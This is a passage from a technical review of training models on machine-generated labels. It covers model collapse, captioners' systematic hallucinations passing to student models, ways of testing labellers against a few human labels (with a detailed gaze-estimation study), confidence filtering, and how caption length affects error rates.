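Whether such results count as collapse depends on the definition. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, a loss of variety and the disappearance of rare cases. The BLIP-2 loop meets the first of these definitions but not the second. *Position* argues that many of the most alarming results depend on completely replacing the earlier data with each generation's output, which it considers unrealistic. It still regards the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

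In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple stories, then trained new models on stories the previous ones had written. When the new stories replaced the earlier data, the error increased with each generation, and it increased faster at a low sampling temperature. Keeping all the earlier data alongside the new stories avoided the increase. When they repeated the comparison with a model that generates faces, replacing the data eventually produced nearly the same face every time. Keeping the earlier data preserved major differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories still disappeared.

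They explained the difference with a sequence of linear models, each fitted to labels from the one before. In a simplified version, fitting a model to one batch of labels adds an independent random error with variance σ². If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after n generations the variance is nσ². If the batches accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/n of the data, and its error changes the model by 1/n as much. The variance is then

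σ² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.64σ². Accumulation thus keeps random errors under control indefinitely.

By the same arithmetic, systematic errors keep growing even when batches accumulate. Suppose only the first batch has human labels, and every later batch adds the same bias b to the previous model's answers. After ten generations, the bias is 9b if each batch replaces the last and about 1.9b if the batches accumulate. The second figure comes from the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, which grows very slowly but without limit as generations are added. Keeping the original human labels therefore slows the drift, but stopping it takes new human labels in each round, as in Taori and Hashimoto's bound.

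In most captioning pipelines, a frozen labeller writes the captions once and a student learns from them, so there is no loop. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. It finds that a model collapses only if it can receive data, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source of its own. A model can therefore train entirely on another model's output without collapsing. Stable labels can still be wrong, as when a frozen captioner mentions a microwave in every kitchen that has a refrigerator.

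### Where a captioner's systematic errors come from

The pattern in the refrigerator example is real. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, that models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether there is a microwave in a kitchen that has a refrigerator but no microwave, because the two often appear together in training data. Objects that are common in the training data, such as people, also turn up in descriptions of images that don't contain them.

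Other errors come from the language model inside the captioner, which is usually much larger than the vision encoder and has learned from far more text. A captioner shown a red banana may describe a yellow one. Bai and colleagues also describe a tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests, and attribute it to training sets with few questions whose correct answer is "no".

A captioner was once a student too, so amplification also applies to it. Suppose its encoder cannot make out a small appliance in the corner of a dim kitchen, and 80% of its training captions for such kitchens mentioned a microwave. The captioner will then most likely mention a microwave every time, which is wrong for every dim kitchen without one. A student with a sharper encoder could detect that the corner is empty, but the captioner's labels would still train it to report a microwave.

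*Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes reports on chest X-rays and may diagnose an enlarged heart whenever it detects a pacemaker. The two often occur together, so a false diagnosis is plausible and hard for a reader to notice.

### Captions compressed into a single vector

Some students never learn to predict the caption's words. In *Omni-Embed-Mini*, Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues (2026) built a search model for text, speech, sound, images, video and documents. A Qwen model wrote a detailed caption for each training item, and a frozen text model turned the caption into one vector, t. The student received the image or recording and learned to produce a vector s close to t. Part of its loss was

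1 − s · t

where both vectors have length 1. Over many similar inputs, this part is smallest when s points in the direction of the average t. As with squared error, the student learns a mean.

This reduces the effect of local errors. If one caption calls a blue car black, its vector moves only a little, because the caption also describes the street, the weather and the driver. Captions of similar scenes contain different mistakes, which move their vectors in different directions. But if most captions of kitchens with a refrigerator add a microwave, their vectors all move the same way, and so does the average. Kurpath and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that "compression is not correction". A single captioner wrote all of their captions, so its biases affect the entire dataset and no other captioner's text offsets them.

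Kurpath and colleagues found that replacing the datasets' original captions with the detailed ones raised the average score over speech, sound, images and video from 23.8 to 30.8, with the largest gain in video. But in all three tests of finding a sound from a text description, the original captions did better. On Clotho, the right recording was among the top five results 18.9% of the time with the original captions and 12.6% with the detailed ones. The detailed captions may have done worse because their style doesn't match the short test descriptions, or because they contain errors. Kurpath and colleagues did not check the captions against the recordings or retrain the model on captions with known errors, so we can't tell which from their results.

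## Choosing the labeller and testing it before training

A student inherits its labeller's systematic errors, so it is worth testing a labeller before training on its output. In *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation*, Lewis and Fu (2026) compared labellers by training the same students with the same recipe on the same 361,045 examples, changing only the source of the labels.

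### The task and the eleven sources

The task is to mark the point in a video frame that a given person is looking at. Robots that interact with people need to do this, often on a small computer, so both students are small vision transformers. ViT-Tiny has 5.7 million parameters and ViT-Small has 21.9 million. Each example is one person in one frame. The student receives the frame and a close-up of the person's head, and outputs a point (x̂, ŷ), with both coordinates running from 0 to 1 across the image. If people put the point at (x, y), then

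error = average of √( (x̂ − x)² + (ŷ − y)² )

A purely horizontal miss of a tenth of the image's width counts as an error of 0.1. Always pointing at the centre of the image gives an error of 0.294, so a labeller that does no better is of little use. The test set has 51,591 examples from 172 clips in three video datasets, and every result is an average over three training runs.

Two of the labellers are specialists. *Gaze-LLE* (Ryan, Bati and colleagues, 2024) adds a small gaze module to a frozen copy of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision encoder. Lewis and Fu used a version trained for gaze only on a separate collection of still images. MTGS works on video and had been trained on two of the three datasets. The general-purpose labeller is InternVL3, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. Lewis and Fu gave it two different prompts. In some runs it named the object the person was looking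 at, and a detector called Grounding DINO found that object in the frame.

| Source of the labels | Label error | ViT-Tiny student | ViT-Small student |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| MTGS | 0.099 | 0.204 | 0.185 |
| Gaze-LLE | 0.114 | 0.204 | 0.187 |
| InternVL3, another face's position in the prompt | 0.286 | 0.291 | 0.289 |
| That face's position, copied | 0.284 | 0.294 | 0.287 |
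| InternVL3, no other face in the prompt | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.330 |
| InternVL3 and detector, face in the prompt | 0.208 | 0.247 | 0.238 |
| InternVL3 and detector, no face in the prompt | 0.289 | 0.275 | 0.274 |
| The same, low-confidence object labels replaced by human ones | 0.222 | 0.267 | 0.269 |
| The same, random object labels replaced by human ones | 0.214 | 0.261 | 0.270 |
| Image centre | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.294 |

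The human labels have an error of zero by definition, because they are the reference.

### A specialist that matches human labels

Gaze-LLE's labels are off by 0.114 on average, but students trained on them did at least as well as students trained on human labels. For ViT-Tiny, the difference was within the margin of error. For ViT-Small, the students trained on Gaze-LLE's labels were better by 0.008 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.013). When Lewis and Fu also gave the students the head's position in the frame, that advantage shrank to 0.003, which could be chance. It is safe to conclude that Gaze-LLE's labels can replace human gaze points here, but people still supplied the head boxes and marked which gazes left the frame.

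The students remain much less accurate than Gaze-LLE, but they are faster. On a laptop processor, ViT-Tiny takes 34 milliseconds per frame and Gaze-LLE takes 1,077.

Lewis and Fu looked for reasons why Gaze-LLE's imperfect labels work so well, and found evidence that they are easier to fit than human labels. ViT-Tiny students trained on Gaze-LLE's labels ended up 0.191 away from those labels, while students trained on human labels ended up 0.208 away from theirs. Even the students trained on human labels landed slightly closer to Gaze-LLE's points (0.200) than to the human ones. Three other explanations had no support. Gaze-LLE's labels are not steadier over time, they don't help more on clips where the human labels jitter, and overall they are about as far from the image centre as the human labels.

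This doesn't settle why the labels are easier to fit. Part of the reason may be that people annotating a video can use earlier and later frames, which the student never receives. The student couldn't predict differences in the labels that depend on those frames, so they would act like random error. Gaze-LLE, like the student, works from a single frame. But MTGS uses the video and its labels are just as easy to fit, so access to other frames can't be the whole reason.

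### When the prompt contains the answer

In one of their two prompts for InternVL3, Lewis and Fu gave the model the head box of the person in question, A, and the head box and face position of someone else in the frame, B. They instructed it to return B's face position if A was looking at B. They picked B by order in the annotation file, regardless of where anyone was looking.

InternVL3 returned B's face position, to within 0.001, on 93.4% of the test examples that had a person B. Qwen3-VL, another vision-language model, did so on 81.1%. Copying B's position is correct when A is looking at B, so a high rate alone doesn't prove that a labeller ignores the image. But the averages imply that A is looking at a person in only about 46% of the test examples, and that person is not always B. A perfect labeller would have returned B's position at most about half the time.

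To measure what the model had added, Lewis and Fu built a baseline that always returns B's face position and never uses the image. Its labels were about as accurate as InternVL3's, and so were the students trained on them. Splitting the errors by what A was looking at shows how the mistake passed to the student:

| Source of the labels | Labels, person | Labels, object | ViT-Tiny, person | ViT-Tiny, object |
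|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | 0.178 | 0.233 |
| Gaze-LLE | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| InternVL3, face in the prompt | 0.149 | 0.403 | 0.168 | 0.397 |
| Copied face position | 0.138 | 0.409 | 0.163 | 0.406 |
| Image centre | 0.284 | 0.302 | 0.284 | 0.302 |

The student reproduced InternVL3's pattern closely. It did well when A was looking at a person, but much worse than guessing the image centre when A was looking at an object. It most likely learned to find another face in the picture and point there, since it never received B's coordinates and so could not have copied them.

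A builder who tested only on people looking at people would have concluded that InternVL3's labels were better than human ones (an error of 0.168 against 0.178). Lewis and Fu found the same effect in UCO-LAEO, a dataset in which every example shows two people looking at each other. ViT-Small students trained on copied positions had an error of 0.109, compared with 0.165 for those trained on human labels. Lewis and Fu left the dataset out of their main results for that reason.

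Overall averages can also hide the problem. Qwen3-VL's labels had almost the same error with B's face in the prompt (0.249) as without it (0.247), but with the face, the error was lower for people (0.147 against 0.226) and higher for objects (0.336 against 0.264). Without the face, Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the image-centre baseline, unlike InternVL3, but both were much less accurate than the specialists. A better prompt or fine-tuning might narrow that gap.

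The same weakness appears in audio. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) describes an audio-language model that replaced an interpretation based on the recording with one suggested in the prompt, although nothing in the audio supported the suggestion.

The copy baseline should therefore apply to any labeller whose prompt includes a possible answer. When Wijngaard and colleagues added the specialist models' estimates, such as the speaker's age, to the prompt, Qwen3-Omni's average rank among six kinds of caption improved from 3.84 to 3.20 (1 is best). We can't tell from that gain whether the captioner checked the estimates against the sound. To find out, a builder could have a rewriter write captions from the estimates alone, then compare the two sets of captions on clips where people know an estimate is wrong. The captioner is copying if it repeats wrong estimates as often as the rewriter does.

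### Scoring candidates on a few examples

The label errors in the first table take seconds to compute once some human labels exist, and they predicted the students' errors well. Across the ten non-human label sources, the rank correlation between label error on validation clips and the ViT-Tiny student's test error was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both errors ranked the sources identically.

Lewis and Fu then repeated the check on small random samples of the 82 validation clips. The two specialists had the lowest label errors in 70% of samples of three clips, 95% of samples of ten, and 99% of samples of twenty. Ten clips contain about 4,800 annotated frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of clips matters more than the number of frames.

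Ten clips were enough because the specialists were so far ahead, with about half the label error of the next best source. Suppose the difference between two labellers averages Δ per clip and varies from clip to clip with standard deviation s. Its standard error over k clips is s/√k, so separating the two reliably takes roughly

k > 4s²/Δ²

Halving the difference between two labellers quadruples the number of clips needed to rank them. Gaze-LLE and MTGS differ by 0.013 on the validation clips, about a seventh of the difference between Gaze-LLE and the next source. If the clip-to-clip variation were the same, ranking these two would take about fifty times as many clips as ranking Gaze-LLE against the next source. The extra clips would hardly have been worth the effort, since the students trained on the two sets of labels were equally good.

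The correlation of 0.91 also overstates how general the check is, because six of the ten sources involve InternVL3, another copies a position from its prompt, and one is a constant. The check is good at rejecting bad labellers but weaker at choosing among good ones. It also can't rank models against people, because human labels score zero, the best possible score, and still didn't produce the best students.

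Builders should run the check on their own kind of data. *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* (2025) compared several speech recognisers as labellers and found that the most accurate one varied by dataset.

When the labels are simple classes, choosing the examples carefully can reduce the human work further. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, present a method called CODA that works in four steps:

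1. Run every candidate on the unlabelled data and take their combined vote as a provisional answer.
2. Use the votes to estimate each candidate's confusion matrix, meaning how often it gives each answer for each true class.
3. Ask a person to label the example expected to reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best by the most.
4. Update the matrices and repeat.

In over half of 26 test tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best candidate's accuracy using fewer than 25 human labels, and in over 80% it needed fewer than 100. But if the candidates have a common ancestor and all make the same mistake, their vote is wrong and unanimous, so CODA is unlikely to select those examples for human labelling. Having people label a few randomly chosen examples as well would help.

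Captions are harder to score because people disagree about them. Wijngaard and colleagues had two people rank captions from seven captioning set-ups for 50 audio clips. The two listeners chose the same best caption for 12 clips, when random choices would have matched for about 7. Their pooled rankings still had the same top two set-ups as the judge's, both versions of MOSS-Audio. The builders also chose Qwen3-Omni, which the judge ranked third and the listeners ranked fifth. It was more than three times as fast as the MOSS-Audio version the builders used, but its short captions had about half the vocabulary. When people disagree this much about labels, 50 examples can rule out the worst labellers but aren't enough to choose between similar ones.

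### Scoring the students against human labels

As in the kitchen example, testing students on their own labellers' labels can favour the worse student. In the gaze study it reversed the ranking:

| ViT-Tiny student trained on | Error against its own labels | Error against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Copied face position | 0.174 | 0.303 |
| InternVL3, no face in the prompt | 0.172 | 0.325 |

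These are validation errors. The two bad students looked best because their labellers followed patterns that were easy to learn.

Average distance can mislead even when it is measured against human labels, because a student that is unsure where to point can lower its average error by staying near the middle of the image. The students trained on labels from InternVL3 and the detector, with no face in the prompt, did this. Their predictions varied at most 37% as much as the human labels, compared with 76% to 83% for students trained on human labels. With random labels replaced, the ViT-Tiny student had an average error of 0.261, better than the 0.291 of the student that had learned to point at faces. But it placed only 6.9% of its points within 0.1 of the human label, compared with 16.3% for the face-pointing student and 6.1% for always choosing the image centre. Lewis and Fu recommend reporting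 the spread of predictions and the share of close hits along with the average.

### Using the labeller's confidence

Many labellers output a confidence score, and people often clean a dataset by discarding or replacing the low-scoring labels. Lewis and Fu tested this on the object labels from Grounding DINO. They replaced every label with a confidence below 0.55, which was 52% of them, with the human label. In a second dataset they replaced the same share at random.

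Random replacement left less error in the object labels, 0.118 compared with 0.134. For students of both sizes trained at three thresholds, selecting by confidence was never significantly better than selecting at random, and it was significantly worse in two of the six comparisons.

The likely reason is that Grounding DINO's confidence score reflects whether it has found a mug, for instance, not whether the person is looking at it. InternVL3 had chosen the object, and its prompt for that step didn't specify whose gaze to follow.

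Confidence can be more useful when it concerns the label itself. *Adapt, Label, Distill* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small object-detection models on boxes drawn by SAM 3, a large segmentation model first fine-tuned on a few human labels. Weighting each box by SAM 3's confidence raised the small model's average precision on images of rubbish from 48.9 to 50.3, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how well a model finds the right objects and places boxes around them.

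Strict thresholds also hurt training in other detection experiments. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) ran 445 training experiments with labels from three detection models, and compared thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for 11 combinations of labeller and dataset. The highest threshold gave the most precise labels and the worst student in every combination. With one labeller on the VOC photographs, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the share of boxes that were correct from about 60% to 94%, but reduced the share of objects with a box from 89% to 56%. A detector learns to treat any area without a box as background, so each discarded box can teach it to ignore a real object.

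In speech, *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (2026) kept only labels with a confidence of at least 0.95. Its students were still less accurate than their labellers on the main test, scoring 83.0% against 86.2% in one setting and 85.0% against 87.9% in another.

Before relying on the labeller's confidence scores, a builder can sort the human-checked examples by score and see whether the low-scoring labels are wrong more often.

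### Whether a stronger labeller gives a better student

The gaze study covers one task, one training recipe and two small students, so its ranking of labellers needs support from elsewhere. In object detection the order holds but the differences shrink. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three labellers on the rubbish images and trained the same small student on each one's boxes:

| Labeller | Labeller's score | Student's score |
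|---|---|---|
| None, human labels only | – | 32.5 |
| YOLOv11x | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| Grounding DINO | 44.6 | 43.2 |
| SAM 3 | 58.8 | 48.0 |

SAM 3 scored 14.2 points higher than Grounding DINO as a labeller, but its student scored only 4.7 points higher than Grounding DINO's student. The weakest labeller's student outscored the labeller itself, which is possible because the student also trained on human labels.

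A large model is not automatically a strong labeller. Without fine-tuning, SAM 3's boxes gave a worse student (32.7) than boxes from a small detector trained on the few human labels (37.9). Fine-tuning on those same human labels, about 5% of the training images, made SAM 3 the better choice. Whether it then helped depended largely on how it compared with a student trained on the human labels alone:

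| Images | SAM 3 after fine-tuning | Student, human labels only | Student, SAM 3's labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish | 58.8 | 30.8 | 51.6 |
| Aerial views | 27.1 | 12.5 | 18.5 |
| Floating waste | 41.1 | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| Fruitjes (industrial) | 64.0 | 60.4 | 68.1 |
| Pigs | 60.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| X-rays | 67.5 | 73.0 | 69.8 |

On the X-rays, SAM 3 was less accurate than the student it was supposed to help, and its labels lowered the student's score. Anyone with some human labels can compare the two models' accuracy before labelling the rest of the data.

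Griffin and colleagues found that recall, the share of real objects that received a box, predicted the student's score better than F1, which combines recall and precision. On driving scenes, the labels with the highest F1 did not produce the best student. Detectors trained on human labels still scored higher overall, by about 4 points on VOC and about 14 on the driving scenes.

Precision seems to matter more when wrong labels are the main problem. *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language* (2026) used image captions to teach a student model to locate spoken words. The best single captioner had a precision of 33.4%, and keeping only what three captioners agreed on raised this to 41.5%. With the study's baseline method, the student's precision over its top ten results rose from 13.8% to 23.6%.

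Outside perception, the evidence is mixed on whether stronger teachers train better students. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of models that classify sprays of particles, found that every student improved with a stronger teacher. In *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026), a text study, students' accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the labels. But *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) paired one small language model with 24 teachers and found that the strongest did not always help most. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the weaker of two teachers was better during pre-training, whereas a stronger one helped later. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that models with 235 and 671 billion parameters often taught reasoning less well than one with 32 billion.

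These text students learn from long worked solutions or from the teacher's full set of probabilities, and a given student can learn more easily from one correct solution than from another. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) therefore scores each teacher using the student's gradients, which are the changes that training on that teacher's text would make to the student's weights. On one set of mathematics problems, the score had an 88% correlation with the student's later performance.

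A gaze point leaves little room for differences in style, so accuracy probably matters more for gaze labels. Captions can vary in style, much like the worked solutions. When *TextTeacher* compared captioners by training an image classifier with each one's text, the shortest captions produced the most accurate classifier and the longest produced the least accurate, with no clear trend in between.

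## Image captions: more detail, more inherited error

How long image captions should be, and whether they should replace the web text or be mixed with it, depends on the student model. A CLIP-style student does best with short captions mixed with web text. Students that answer questions or generate images can use much longer captions, but longer captions usually contain more mistakes.

### Mixing captions with web text

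Nguyen and colleagues mixed web text with BLIP2 captions. They used a CLIP model to score how well each photograph matched its web text, and kept the text for the best matches (the top 30%, for example). They captioned the other photographs with BLIP2 and dropped any new pair that scored below the same threshold. With the 30% setting, the student averaged 38.0% on retrieval, slightly below the 41.7% from BLIP2 captions alone but almost twice the 19.7% from filtered web text.

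BLIP2's captions matched their images better on average than the web text did, but they contained fewer distinct three-word sequences, a gap that widened as the dataset grew. That widening gap may be why the mixture's lead on ImageNet shrank at larger scales.

Benchmark scores turned out to be a poor guide to choosing a captioner. The usual measure, CIDEr, rewards overlap with human captions. Fine-tuning BLIP2 on COCO's human captions raised its CIDEr score from 80.6 to 119.7, but made its captions less varied and its students worse at classification. OpenCLIP-CoCa, another captioner, showed the same pattern:

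| Captioner | CLIPScore of captions | Distinct three-word sequences | Student, ImageNet | Student, Flickr retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 0.737 | 2.72 million | 28.1% | 50.7% |
| BLIP2, fine-tuned on COCO | 0.711 | 1.97 million | 22.7% | 54.9% |
| CoCa | 0.752 | 4.45 million | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| CoCa, fine-tuned on COCO | 0.702 | 1.81 million | 25.2% | 54.2% |

Models trained on captions from the fine-tuned captioners were worse only at classification. They were better at retrieval on Flickr, probably because its human captions resemble COCO's. CLIPScore tracked ImageNet accuracy better than CIDEr did, but the captioner with the highest CLIPScore was the worst of these captioners for retrieval.

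Later work has mostly confirmed the case for mixing. Lai and colleagues varied the proportions and found that CLIP did best overall with about 40% to 50% web text and the rest short captions. A student trained only on longer captions, of 40 to 60 tokens, scored 27.3% on ImageNet, compared with 49.1% for one trained only on short captions. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP also tends to get worse as the share of long captions in a mixture rises. To address this, it adds a classification loss that lets the student learn from the details in long captions without a carefully tuned mixture.

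The student trained on longer captions had learned more about images than its low score suggests. When Lai and colleagues froze its image encoder and trained a simple classifier on top with ImageNet's labels, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 75.7%. The student trained on web text reached 78.3% in the same test. So most of the loss was in connecting images to short class names, which matters for zero-shot use but much less for someone who only needs the encoder.

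### Several captions for each image

Asking for different kinds of caption can also add variety. In *Role-SynthCLIP*, Huangfu, Wang and Wang (2025) prompted models to describe each image from several viewpoints, such as a composition analyst's. A CLIP student trained on one million of these image-caption pairs ranked the right answer first in 64.1% of COCO searches, 2.8 points more than the best earlier student trained on five million model-captioned pairs.

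Training on more types of caption can improve one task and worsen another. When Lai and colleagues combined web text with all their caption types, the student found the right COCO caption for an image 70.1% of the time, up from 66.7% with web text and short captions, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 66.6% to 64.9%. For image generators, *i1* found that several captions per image helped most when there were few training images.

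Several captions from one model give the student more wording, but they are likely to share that model's systematic errors.

### Why longer captions contain more mistakes

If a caption makes n assertions and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each assertion independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, 12% of Lai and colleagues' short captions, which average 2.5 assertions, would contain at least one error, compared with 47% of their densest captions, which average 12.2.

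Captioners may also become less reliable as they write. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises research showing that a model relies more on its own text and less on the image as the caption grows. But the size of the effect varies. In *FarSLIP* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, a manual check of 200 samples found that 88% of brief captions and 80% of long ones had no errors. Counting mistakes were the most common errors, followed by occasional vague descriptions of position. Some captions also repeated terms from the prompt, such as "bounding box".

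A better captioner can write more without making more mistakes. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, trained a captioner at Tencent to avoid hallucinations and used it to recaption images from two existing datasets. They checked 1,000 captions from each set:

| Captions | Details per caption | Wrong details | Captions without hallucinations |
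|---|---|---|---|
| CapsFusion | 2.6 | 14% | 72.3% |
| Same dataset, Tencent's captioner | 6.9 | 5.4% | 73.9% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 7.0 | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| Same dataset, Tencent's captioner | 6.6 | 5.6% | 73.3% |

On the CapsFusion images, the new captions had more than twice as many details, yet about the same share of them were free of hallucinations. The link between detail and error therefore depends heavily on the captioner, and a builder should measure errors per detail as well as per caption.

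### From captions to student: the 2024 experiment

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, tested whether students inherit such errors. They compared COCO's human captions with three sets of model-based captions for the same training images:

- **ShareGPT4V** produces long descriptions using GPT-4V.
- **FuseCap** runs an object detector and other vision models on the image, and ChatGPT merges their outputs with the original caption.
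- **CapsFusion** has ChatGPT merge the original caption with one by BLIP.

ChatGPT does the rewriting in the last two. In one example, the human caption describes a woman smiling over dinner, and FuseCap's version adds a smiling man with red hair who is not in the image.

Hirota and colleagues then fine-tuned a BLIP captioner on each set for five epochs and had it caption COCO's validation images. They measured hallucination with CHAIR, which covers 80 kinds of object:

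CHAIR = captions naming at least one absent object ÷ all captions

A second version divides the number of absent objects mentioned by the number of all objects mentioned.

LIC measures how gender-stereotyped captions are. It uses two classifiers, one trained to guess a person's gender from the captions being tested and the other from human captions. The original method masks explicit words such as "woman". LIC is the first classifier's accuracy minus the second's. A high value means that the remaining words, such as those about clothes or activities, reveal more about gender than they would in human captions.

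Two other measures concern gender. Gender error is the share of captions that call a woman a man or the reverse. Recall disparity is the difference between how often captions mention an object when the picture shows a man and how often they mention it when the picture shows a woman, averaged across object types. Each cell in the table gives the score for the training captions, then the score for the student's captions, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

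| Training captions | Average length, tokens | CHAIR | LIC | Gender error | Recall disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11 | 0 → 4.7 | 0 → 5.5 | 0 → 3.1 | 7.0 → 7.8 |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 3.5 → 7.2 | 1.2 → 6.3 | 1.4 → 4.2 | 7.6 → 8.8 |
| FuseCap | 40 | 9.2 → 13.2 | 14.3 → 17.3 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 9.9 → 16.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 20.7 → 21.5 | 17.4 → 14.3 | 2.5 → 3.4 | 24.9 → 30.5 |

The students inherited hallucination from their training captions. Their CHAIR scores rank in the same order as those of the captions, and the student trained on ShareGPT4V captions named an absent object more than four times as often as the one trained on human captions.

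### Did the students amplify the errors?

Hirota and colleagues also conclude that students amplify the problems, reporting an average increase of 59.5% in hallucination. That figure matches the average relative rise in the object-level version of CHAIR across the three model-based sets. CapsFusion contributes most to it, with a rate that doubled from a low base of 2.2% to 4.4%. The average excludes human captions because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. In percentage points, their student showed the largest increase, from 0% to 3.1%.

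Human captions score zero largely because of how the measures are defined. LIC uses human captions as its baseline, and CHAIR in its original form counts an object as present if a human caption mentions it. But the CHAIR score of 4.7 for the BLIP captioner trained on human captions does show how often such a model names absent objects when its training captions contain none by that measure.

This gives a way to test for amplification. Suppose each student repeats its training captions' errors at the same rate, a, and also makes errors of its own as often as the student of human captions does. If the two kinds of error are independent, its CHAIR score should be

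1 − (1 − a)(1 − 0.047)

| Training captions | Expected CHAIR without amplification | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| CapsFusion | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| FuseCap | 13.5 | 13.2 |
| ShareGPT4V | 24.4 | 21.5 |

All three students hallucinated slightly less than this calculation predicts. The calculation is rough because it ignores that a student writing longer captions has more chances to make its own errors, but accounting for this would raise the predicted scores further. Inherited errors and ordinary captioning mistakes can therefore explain the results without amplification.

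The gender results are mixed. LIC fell for ShareGPT4V and rose less for FuseCap than for human captions. Recall disparity is better evidence of amplification, because it rose by about six points for FuseCap and ShareGPT4V but by only 0.8 for human captions. The gap does not always follow the stereotype. For example, ShareGPT4V mentioned handbags far more reliably when the picture showed a man.

Hirota and colleagues also report that gender bias and hallucination rise with the share of an image's objects that the captions mention. For the training captions, that share explains 99% of the variation in LIC and 80% of the variation in CHAIR. But each figure comes from only four caption sets, which fall into two pairs. Human captions and CapsFusion mention 43% and 45% of the objects, while FuseCap and ShareGPT4V mention 59% and 62%. A line through two tight pairs will fit well whatever causes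 the difference between them. FuseCap and ShareGPT4V mention almost the same share of objects, yet ShareGPT4V's CHAIR score is more than twice FuseCap's. LIC also tends to rise with caption length because a longer caption can correctly mention more clothes and accessories.

In this experiment, when these methods added detail to captions, they also added errors, and a captioner trained on the resulting captions made more errors of the same kind. This conclusion is narrower than the experiment's title suggests.

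### Students that answer questions

The effect is harder to find when the student answers questions instead of writing captions. Lai and colleagues trained versions of a small vision-language model on different kinds of captions, then on the same instruction data. The version trained on the densest captions had the best average score across standard tests (58.7, compared with 57.9 for short captions and 57.6 for web text). They expected the densest captions to contain the most hallucinations, but the model trained on them did no worse on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture (85.1, compared with 84.4 for short captions).

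The closest test with current captioners is by Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*. They had ten models caption the same 1.2 million images and trained two vision-language students on each set, along with the same 665,000 instruction examples. They also fine-tuned two image generators on smaller samples. To measure the captioners, they had people write long descriptions of 300 other images and break them into 14,965 facts. A language model compared each caption with the facts for its image and marked every fact as right, wrong or not mentioned:

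coverage = 100 × (right + wrong) ÷ all facts

precision = 100 × right ÷ (right + wrong)

Six of the ten captioners show the pattern:

| Captioner | Coverage | Precision | Vision-language students | Image generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.5 | 86.1 | 60.2 | 73.5 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62.0 | 85.4 | 61.0 | 72.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5 | 72.6 | 57.3 | 71.0 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 48.3 | 65.2 | 58.5 | 70.1 |
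| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 41.2 | 50.4 | 59.2 | 65.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 43.5 | 45.1 | 58.3 | 65.4 |

About half of the facts that the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA captioner mentioned were wrong, yet the vision-language students trained on its captions scored higher than those trained on captions from InternVL3.5-8B. Liu and colleagues fitted each student's score as a linear function of coverage and precision. For the vision-language students, ten more points of coverage was associated with a score 1.2 or 2.2 points higher, depending on the student, and precision had no significant effect.

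They also say that precision dominates performance on hallucination tests, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.124). The least precise captioner, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, led to the lowest POPE score of the ten (81.1) for the student with a CLIP encoder, but the highest (88.9) for the student with a newer SigLIP encoder and a different language model.

Liu and colleagues' precision measure may hide part of the effect. If a caption invents a dog, the list usually contains no fact about a dog, so the mistake doesn't count. The measure mostly covers errors about things that are in the picture, such as a wrong colour, and misses many of the invented objects that CHAIR was designed to catch.

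Better captions seem to produce better student models overall. Zhang and colleagues report gains of at least 6.2% over web text on 15 vision-language tasks, using the same images. *CapRL++* (2026) also held the images fixed and found that training on its captions gave results more than 2% better than training on those of two earlier datasets. But the captions compared may differ in detail and style as well as accuracy, so these gains don't show how much of the improvement comes from fewer errors.

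### Students that generate images

Accuracy appears to matter more for image generators. In *CAPEval*, ten more points of precision was associated with a gain of 1.9 or 2.4 points, and coverage had no significant effect. The two LLaVA captioners are far less precise than the others, but they don't explain the whole result. Repeating the regression on the other eight captioners' average scores still gives a coefficient of about 0.12 for precision, compared with 0.02 for coverage.

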